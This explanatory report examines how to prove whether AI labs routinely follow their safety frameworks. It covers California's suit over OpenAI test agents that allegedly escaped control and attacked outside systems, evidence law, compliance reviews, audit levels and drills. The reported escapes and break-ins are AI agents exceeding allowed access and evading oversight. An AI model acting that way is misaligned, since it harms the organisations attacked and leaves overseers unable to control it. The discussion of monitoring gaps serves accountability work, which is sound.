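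Nobody outside the labs knows how often staff follow the procedure. To estimate this, a lab would need to record whether staff followed it in ordinary runs as well as in the ones that went wrong.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 the California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the Superior Court in San Francisco for unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit follows the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing".

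The policy at issue appears to include the Preparedness Framework. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports an allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring the framework calls for. It also says the state wants an injunction, repayment of profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the injunction probably matters more to both sides.

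OpenAI announced the same day that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). The promise covers future tests, so it doesn't answer the allegations about past ones. Nor should anyone treat it as an admission, for the same reason that courts don't treat repairs after an accident as one. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment for *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* but printed no reply. After the July incident, OpenAI had acknowledged that it did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

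### Eighty out of how many?

A count of 80 losses of control means little without the number of comparable tests OpenAI ran. If it ran 2,000, it lost control in 4 per cent of them. If it ran two million, the rate is 0.004 per cent. Even the lower rate might be unacceptable for agents that can break into hospitals' computers, but it would be poor evidence that losing control was routine.

An escape is also different from a departure from policy. Staff might have followed every rule and lost control because the test environment was weak, just as Cajun's workers could count perfectly and still send out short loads. Or they might have skipped the monitoring thousands of times without any agent escaping. With the invented figures above, about 41,000 runs would produce 80 incidents. Staff would have followed the procedure in 39 of those incidents and departed from it in 41. About 2,000 other departures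 would have had no visible result. OpenAI could then truthfully claim 95 per cent compliance, while the state could truthfully claim that half the incidents involved a breach.

The count of 80 may also be incomplete. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face days later, so it may have missed other escapes that no victim reported. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports an allegation that the company disclosed only 28 of the incidents. But one flaw in a test environment could have caused dozens of escapes, in which case the 80 would be closer to a single failure than to a pattern of conduct.

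What the state has to prove depends on the charge. For the charge that OpenAI misled the public, it also depends on the exact wording of the company's assurances. If OpenAI promised constant oversight, a few unmonitored runs would make the promise false, but if it promised only robust monitoring, the state would have to show that the company's monitoring was too weak to be called robust. The phrase "constant oversight" in the complaint's introduction is Bonta's, so the state will need OpenAI's own words.

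To prove that OpenAI broke its policies in a particular test, the state needs the version of the policy then in force, proof that it covered research runs, and the logs of that test. Evidence of routine would help mainly where logs are missing. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. It alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is right, the state may have trouble establishing any total.

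OpenAI could defend itself by proving that it routinely monitored its tests. It would need the number of runs, the share with monitoring on, and evidence that somebody responded to the alerts. It would also need to show that the July runs belonged to the group it usually monitored, which its own acknowledgement makes difficult. If OpenAI regularly monitored its riskiest workloads but not some others, a perfect record on the first group would be no evidence that it monitored a run in the second. Proving any of this would require OpenAI to produce the records that the state says it has refused to hand over.

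The lab could also argue that staff followed the policy and the agents escaped anyway. That might defeat the allegation about internal policies, but it would hardly help against the nuisance claim, because the lab would in effect be conceding that the policy didn't protect the public.

### California's rules of evidence

A California court will apply the state's Evidence Code to this suit, not Rule 406. Section 1105, as printed in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (1965), makes "otherwise admissible evidence of habit or custom" admissible to prove conduct on a specified occasion. Section 1101(a), in Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 1101*, bars the use of evidence of a person's character for the same purpose. Section 175, as it appears in papers on the California Courts website, includes corporations in the code's definition of a person, so the bar can protect a company.

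| | Federal rules | California |
|---|---|---|
| Routine as proof of one act | Rule 406 allows it | Section 1105 allows it |
| Organisations | Rule 406 names them | Section 1105 refers only to "habit or custom" |
| Corroboration and eyewitnesses | Rule 406 requires neither | Section 1105 doesn't mention them |
| Character as proof of one act | Rule 404 bars it | Section 1101(a) bars it |
| Carelessness as a trait | Part of the general bar | Section 1104 bars it separately |
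| Other acts, to prove knowledge or a plan | Rule 404 allows them | Section 1101(b) allows them |

The two systems will usually give the same answer, but California courts may be less receptive to evidence about deliberate decisions. Alexi, a legal research service, quotes the 2019 decision *People v. Koplen*, in which a California appeals court described habit as consistent and semi-automatic. That was a criminal case about an individual, and a court might be more flexible with a company's custom. But if a judge took the description literally, a lab would find it much easier to prove a routine in how engineers answer monitoring alerts than in how executives decide on launches.

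California courts have also used a company's custom to set the standard of care, whereas under section 1105 custom is evidence of what somebody did. The California Supreme Court's *Fowler v. Key System* (1951) takes a passage from an earlier case about a streetcar that regularly stopped at a particular place. The earlier court thought that the public could reasonably rely on the practice, and that a departure from it was important evidence of negligence. Bonta has pleaded nuisance and unfair competition, so the passage would bear on his case only indirectly. Still, a lab that proves it always monitors its tests would probably find it harder to explain a test it didn't monitor.

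### When a list of past violations becomes character evidence

In the complaint, Bonta blames the July attack on an "internal culture" at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety. Section 1101(a) bars the state from using a list of 80 incidents to argue that OpenAI is a careless company and was therefore careless in July, even though the list would support that inference in ordinary conversation. Section 1104, which Justia also reproduces, specifically bars using someone's general care or skill to prove the quality of their conduct on one occasion.

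The same incidents may also be admissible to prove what OpenAI knew. For example, if an agent escaped in June and engineers discussed it by email, the state could use the email to prove that OpenAI knew in July that its test environment leaked. This works only for incidents that OpenAI had noticed before the attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs, but only ignoring a sign implies that OpenAI knew about it.

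Past incidents can also help to prove a plan. The court in *Koplen* said that their common features must point to a plan and not merely to a series of similar spontaneous acts. Several unmonitored research runs would point to a plan if a manager had told staff to leave monitoring off for large runs, but 80 agents getting out through 80 unrelated holes would not.

To prove a habit or custom, the state would have to show that staff repeatedly did the same thing in the same situation, such as starting large runs before the monitoring was ready. It would also have to show roughly how often they waited. OpenAI's custom depends on what its staff did or failed to do before each incident in the complaint. That could have been the same every time, even though the targets ranged from code databases to a foreign government's health records and OpenAI's own infrastructure, because the agents chose the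 targets.

For the charge of misleading the public, the bar doesn't apply to incidents that the state offers as part of the practice OpenAI misdescribed. A lawyer can sort the listed incidents by checking whether the argument from each one still works without a claim about what kind of company OpenAI is. For example, the state can argue that OpenAI knew the environment leaked because it had leaked in June, but not that OpenAI probably wasn't paying attention in July because it had let agents escape in June.

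### A suit against five companies

Also in November 2026, Public Citizen and three other organisations brought a private suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The filing, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, seeks an injunction under the same unfair competition statute as the state's first claim. Its opening paragraph lists incidents including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to the complaint's footnotes, all the incidents in that paragraph involve OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are not evidence of what Google, Meta or SpaceX routinely does.

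Routine practice may matter less in this suit, because the plaintiffs mainly argue that no reliable method of controlling these systems exists. If they are right, a company could follow its safety framework at every launch and still endanger the public. Proof of perfect compliance would not rebut that argument, though it might help a company show that it took reasonable care.

The Federal Trade Commission enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices. If it investigated whether a lab had misled its customers, it would need to compare the lab's promises with its conduct. If it then sued in federal court, Rule 406 would apply.

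## Setting up a compliance check at an AI lab

The lawyers in these suits have to reconstruct a lab's routine from whatever records survive and whatever the lab hands over. A reviewer who starts before anything goes wrong is in a much better position, because she can decide in advance which records the lab will keep. Suppose she has a one-year contract with Aldermoor, an invented company that launches about ten models a year and has published a safety framework.

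### Setting the rules in January

She starts by rewriting each clause of the framework as a trigger, a required response, a deadline and a record. She sends the list to Aldermoor's lawyers and asks for any disagreements in writing. They may never agree on some points, such as whether a new reasoning mode for an old model needs fresh tests, and for those she will keep two tallies, one for each reading. But the company has to choose its reading before it knows which launch would fail under it. OpenAI and xAI explained their narrow readings only after a launch had made those readings useful to them.

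Next she opens a register with a row for every occasion, including those she will never examine. She fills it from the systems that deploy models, start training runs and page staff, and then compares it with the safety team's own list. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call the danger here "portfolio blindness". An auditor can correctly find that a company's flagship is well controlled and miss a riskier preview build, a version tuned for one customer, or an internal tool with wider permissions than the public product. Four rows of Aldermoor's register might look like this:

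| Date | Trigger | Required response | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Launch of a small model | Finish evaluations before launch | Output files dated 27 February | Followed |
| 19 March | Security alert at 02:14 | Clear it or pause the activity by 02:44 | Paging log: cleared at 02:31 | Followed |
| 8 April | New reasoning mode for an old model | New evaluations if the change is material | None; the lab says it wasn't material | Disputed |
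| 21 April | Preview for two customers | Finish evaluations before launch | Output files dated 24 April | Departure, reported by the lab |

On her first day she also asks Aldermoor to stop deleting evaluation outputs, approvals, paging logs, access records and the chat channats where staff discuss launches. For files too sensitive to copy, the lab can give her a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anybody edits the file. If the code still matches when she opens the file in October, nobody has altered the file since she received the code. The lab will sometimes refuse to show her a record. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses without adequate justification, as financial auditors do.

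She examines every launch, because there are so few. For daily procedures, she draws a random sample and doesn't tell the lab in advance which occasions it includes. She may also examine alerts that arrived at night or in the week before a big launch, when staff had most reason to skip steps. She should report those separately, since mixing them into the random sample would distort the compliance rate.

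Then she interviews staff one at a time, engineers before managers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why staff might hold back. They may fear retaliation, think that speaking up changes nothing, have a stake in the company's success, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Private interviews, anonymous surveys and a written statement from the company of what staff may tell her all help. She should interview enough people that a manager can't work out who told her what. She should ask "Tell me about the last alert you handled" rather than "Do you follow the alert procedure?", because she can check the answer against the log. She asks the managers too, because a procedure that a manager describes but none of the engineers recognise may not be routine practice.

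At the end of the year, she publishes the departures from the procedure, along with the number of occasions she checked, how she chose them, and who discovered each departure. She might write, "Aldermoor finished its evaluations before nine of its ten launches. For the tenth, a preview for two customers, it finished three days late and reported the delay itself."

### Three versions of a compliance review

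Homewood and colleagues wrote the most detailed guide to compliance reviews. They define a compliance review as an independent outside party's assessment of whether a company follows its own safety framework, as distinct from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews when the guide appeared in May 2025.

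No single kind of firm seems right for the job. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of compliance work and of keeping secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but, in 2025, had never done a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour having one hire the other for anything beyond the cheapest version. They set out three versions, which a company can mix:

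| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | Also internal documents, approval emails and staff interviews | Also test results, system logs and observation of people at work |
| Method | Grade the framework's own wording | Test a short list of controls | Test a detailed list of controls |
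| Made public | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| After a bad result | Nothing waits | Some launches or training may wait for a few key areas | The same, for more areas |
| Timing | When the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist review could establish that Aldermoor has a safety committee and that its board discussed the framework, but almost nothing about the company's routine practice, because the review relies on documents. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that charts and minutes are too high-level to show where staff have drifted from the policy. They also warn that a company free to choose the review date might wait until its compliance looks good.

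With approval emails and interviews, the reviewer could check whether somebody signed off each launch beforehand, and whether the engineers and their managers give the same account of it. She would still have to trust any claim in an email that the tests passed. Only the comprehensive version gives her the test results, which she would need to catch a false tick on a launch form.

In a control framework, the company breaks a broad objective into specific controls. To keep its safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release, it might assign two people to monitor the safety case, review the threats every quarter and hold a check-in meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls. This is far better than grading a phrase like "solicit internal and external feedback", but the sample form that Homewood and colleagues offer has only "Yes"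 and "No" for each control. If Aldermoor held the check-in meeting after seven of ten releases, the form needs a way to record "7 of 10". The reviewer also needs to pick occasions at random, because a reviewer who randomly selected the check-in meeting as a control could still look only at the one release for which the lab had kept good minutes.

None of the three versions requires the company to publish how many occasions the reviewer examined. A company could include that number in a summary report with very little effort.

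### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a broader audit, which would examine the safety and security of the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and judge it against regulations and good practice as well as its own promises. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence an audit can support. The costs are their own rough estimates, which they describe as very uncertain. The last column applies their levels to routine practice.

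| Level | Time and access | Cost | What it could establish about practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; testing from outside, a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | That written procedures exist, with no glaring mismatch to the policy |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; sampled logs, decision records, interviews across teams | $1 million or more | What staff did on the occasions examined |
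| AAL-3, high | Years; any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | What staff did on nearly every major occasion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | The same, even if the company is trying to hide something |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on what the company says. Brundage and colleagues say such an audit can't detect a gap between the company's documents and what its staff do, which is what a compliance review is meant to check for. A clean AAL-1 audit therefore shows very little about a lab's routine practice.

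AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor can find people ignoring a policy. She reruns some of the company's tests to check that staff ran them as described, and reads release checklists and decision records. Brundage and colleagues' example of a conclusion at this level is that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". That covers only one launch, so to establish a routine she would have to repeat the work for the other launches, or for a random selection of them.

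She would also be relying on the company for the total number of launches. AAL-2 can miss training runs and systems that the company doesn't disclose, so a perfect score might leave out the launches that went badly. AAL-3 addresses this with compute accounting, which involves tracking what the company's chips were doing and looking for large amounts of computing that the listed models don't account for. The auditor also reviews big decisions as the company makes them, instead of reconstructing them months later. AAL-4 adds hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers and unannounced inspections, and resembles arms treaty verification.

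Brundage and colleagues treat AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI companies in general and want the leading ones to aim for AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. AAL-2 seems the right target for a reviewer like Aldermoor's, provided she builds the register herself. AAL-4 would be excessive for finding out whether busy people skip steps, and makes more sense where someone suspects deliberate concealment.

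Their warning that audits can go out of date applies at every level. A company may change a model's filters, tools or instructions after the audit, and a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Aldermoor's reviewer should therefore state which versions of the models and framework her tally covers.

### Drills

Aldermoor's register will probably contain nothing about the clauses that matter most, because in an ordinary year no model crosses a danger threshold. But the reviewer can create some occasions for applying them. Homewood and colleagues mention incident-response run-throughs among the tests a reviewer could carry out on live systems.

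Nuclear power stations also depend on drills, because a control-room crew may go a whole career without a real emergency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore requires plants to hold exercises, and the oversight scheme it introduced in 2000 measures how staff perform in them. The scheme counts an opportunity each time a drill or real event requires staff to classify an emergency, notify the authorities or recommend protective measures for the public. The plant reports the percentage of opportunities that staff handled accurately and on time over two years, and a score below 90 per cent brings closer oversight. The scheme thus defines a trigger, a response and a deadline for rare events, and counts how often a response was required. It can't establish that a crew would do as well in a real accident.

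Crews usually know that they are in a drill, and unannounced tests can produce much worse results. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners' ordinary records could hardly have revealed this, because very few passengers try to carry a bomb onto a plane and screeners can't log a weapon they don't notice.

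At Aldermoor, the reviewer could arrange for a test agent to break into a dummy server behind a real security boundary. The monitor pages the staff on duty, who have the usual 30 minutes to respond. The boundary has to be real because staff could correctly dismiss an alert about a fake one. Only the reviewer and one executive know about the test, and the paging system records the times. The reviewer should plant few such alerts, perhaps a dozen among several hundred real ones, so that staff don't start assuming that alerts are tests.

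Faking a model's crossing of a danger threshold is harder. She could give the safety team invented results for a new model and see whether the warning reaches the people who can stop the launch. She would have to end the exercise before anyone made a decision based on the false data, and the team might realize the results were invented as soon as someone reran a test. Exercises like this can uncover mundane but serious faults, such as a stop command that doesn't work or a deputy who doesn't know she has that role.

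Drills reveal much less about whether executives would halt a flagship model, because the lab loses nothing by halting in a drill. Even an executive who believed the results were real would lose only a few hours before learning otherwise. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra in August 2026, though ambiguous, is better evidence of willingness than a dozen drills. The reviewer should therefore list drills under their own heading in the register and never add them to the count of real occasions.

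### A year at Aldermoor

The plan below uses invented numbers. The percentages are limits at 95 per cent confidence, worked out as for the earlier tallies.

| Procedure | Expected occasions | Number examined | Strongest conclusion if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each request for access to a model's weights | 1,000 | 100, at random | Staff skipped approval for fewer than 3% of the year's requests |
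| Clear each security alert or pause the activity within 30 minutes | 400 | 60, at random | Staff missed the deadline for fewer than 5% of the year's alerts |
| Decide before each minor update whether it needs new evaluations | 36 | 24, at random | At most 2 of the 36 updates went out without a decision |
| Finish evaluations before each launch | 10 | 10 | Staff did so at every launch this year, though the underlying departure rate could be as high as 26% |
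| Publish a risk report each quarter | 4 | 4 | All four were on time, though the underlying rate could be as high as 53% |
| Respond to planted alerts (drill) | 12 | 12 | Staff would miss fewer than about 22% of similar alerts |
| Withhold a model that crosses a danger threshold | 0 | 0, plus one exercise | Nothing about real conduct; the exercise shows only that staff know the steps |

For minor updates, the reviewer can rule out three missing decisions but not two. If three were missing, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance that all of them were among the 12 updates she didn't examine. If two were missing, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

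At least one response during the year will probably be late. If she finds one among the 60 alerts, the limit rises from 5 to about 8 per cent, but her follow-up matters more than the new figure. If the late response came at three in the morning, when one engineer was covering two teams, she should examine every night alert in the register, because the problem may be confined to the night shift. She would learn less from another 60 alerts spread evenly over the day.

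The check would take about 45 working days, assuming 20 minutes for each access request and each alert, two hours for each update, three days for each launch and half a day for each risk report. That excludes interviews, drills and disputes with lawyers. The ten launches take up two thirds of the time. The person running the check could save time by sampling them, but a missed step does the most harm at a launch, and she could no longer say that staff complied at every one.

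### Cost, secrecy and who pays

Aldermoor might reasonably object that the reviewer's fee is the smaller part of the cost. Homewood and colleagues point out that senior managers must negotiate terms, lawyers must supervise what the reviewer sees, and engineers must stop work to talk to her. Some of these costs are no lower for a small company, so a review could be too expensive for one. The objection is weak for the large developers that California's law covers, because even a $1 million audit would take a tiny share of their revenue.

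Secrecy is a more serious worry. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest reading rooms, escorts, a log of every file the reviewer opens, and splitting the work so that no one reviewer sees everything. To establish that staff finished a test before a launch, a compliance reviewer needs dates, names and proof that the output exists, but not the model's weights or any dangerous instructions the test involved. Security alerts are an exception, and she should read them on the lab's premises because a list of them could help an attacker find weak points.

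Lawyers will also want secrecy because a written finding that staff skipped a test could help somebody sue. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review may establish negligence if it shows that the company knew of a danger and did nothing. A lab can reduce this risk by hiring a law firm to do the review, since legal privilege can protect the firm's findings. After the Attorney General's suit, lab lawyers will probably push for privilege, but the public should discount any review whose findings stay privileged, because findings it can't see give it no assurance.

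The deepest problem is that the lab usually chooses and pays the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues say that her fee must not depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because she may still expect to lose next year's contract or her access if her report is harsh. They want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company, auditing firms to avoid relying on one client for much of their income, and people to wait before moving between labs and auditors. In other industries, firms commonly consider themselves too dependent on a client that provides 10 or 15 per cent of their annual fees. There are so few frontier AI companies that an AI auditor might struggle to stay below that. At AAL-3, somebody other than the company would have to pay, and Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards such arrangements by the end of 2026.

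In the meantime, a long fixed contract that requires the lab to publish its reasons for any early termination would help. The register would also help, because a reviewer who wants to please her client would find it harder to shade a count such as "9 of 10" than a written description when a successor could check the same ten rows.

### Passing an easy test

The Midas Project's objection, which Gallagher made about Anthropic's thinner framework, is that a lab can easily pass an audit against a document that promises little. The objection is correct, and a better reviewer wouldn't solve the problem. Homewood and colleagues concede that vague commitments can be easy to meet, and that reviewing them may become box-ticking. If reviews became common, labs would also have a new reason to weaken their promises before a review.

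It helps to publish what the reviewer couldn't test. Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring her to point out commitments that need a clearer definition. She could also give totals, such as "Aldermoor's framework has 18 commitments. Staff followed all seven that I could check. The other 11 are too vague to check." Readers would then know how much of the framework the clean result covers. If she can check only five commitments in next year's framework, she should report that too.

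A compliance check tests whether a lab keeps its promises, and someone else has to judge whether those promises are good enough. Brundage and colleagues would give both jobs to the same auditors, but there is a case for separating them. A reviewer who thinks a framework is weak may read its clauses more strictly than the lab wrote them, and a lab is more likely to let an auditor check its launches against the framework if she won't also be publicly judging the framework itself. The public still needs both answers, because perfect compliance with a weak framework could be more dangerous than a few lapses from a strong one.

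### Where checks stand in December 2026

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

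It had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board committee has the least firm deadline, since the companies "will aim to" have it meet by that same date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

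Outsiders will be able to check whether the companies hired auditors if the companies name them. It will be harder to find out what the auditors do. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies are also due to hire them a month before the minimum standards have to exist, so an auditor who started work on 1 January might have no agreed standards to test against. That could be an advantage if she used the month to build a register and argue about definitions. The accord, as Mascellino describes it, requires her to assess whether the controls work but not whether staff follow the company's safety framework, though a lab could ask her to assess both.

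Anthropic acted before the deadlines. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says the company has begun giving a team from METR access like an employee's, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio and Accenture also work as evaluators, and Anthropic is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Access like an employee's could reach the records that an AAL-2 audit needs. But METR may not use it to count occasions, because the purpose of a risk assessment is to determine how dangerous a company's models are, and METR could do that well without tallying late tests. The four evaluators that OpenAI promised in November might not count occasions either.

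Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model through an interface or the source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. The power to demand documents is more useful than the power to evaluate models for establishing a routine, because a new test can't show what staff did before a launch.

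The Commission has so far used the milder of these powers, sending OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October about the tests in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Act exempts research, however, and the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers the escapes. If these experts are right, the Commission could ask how the two companies prepared their launches but might have no power to ask how they ran the tests.
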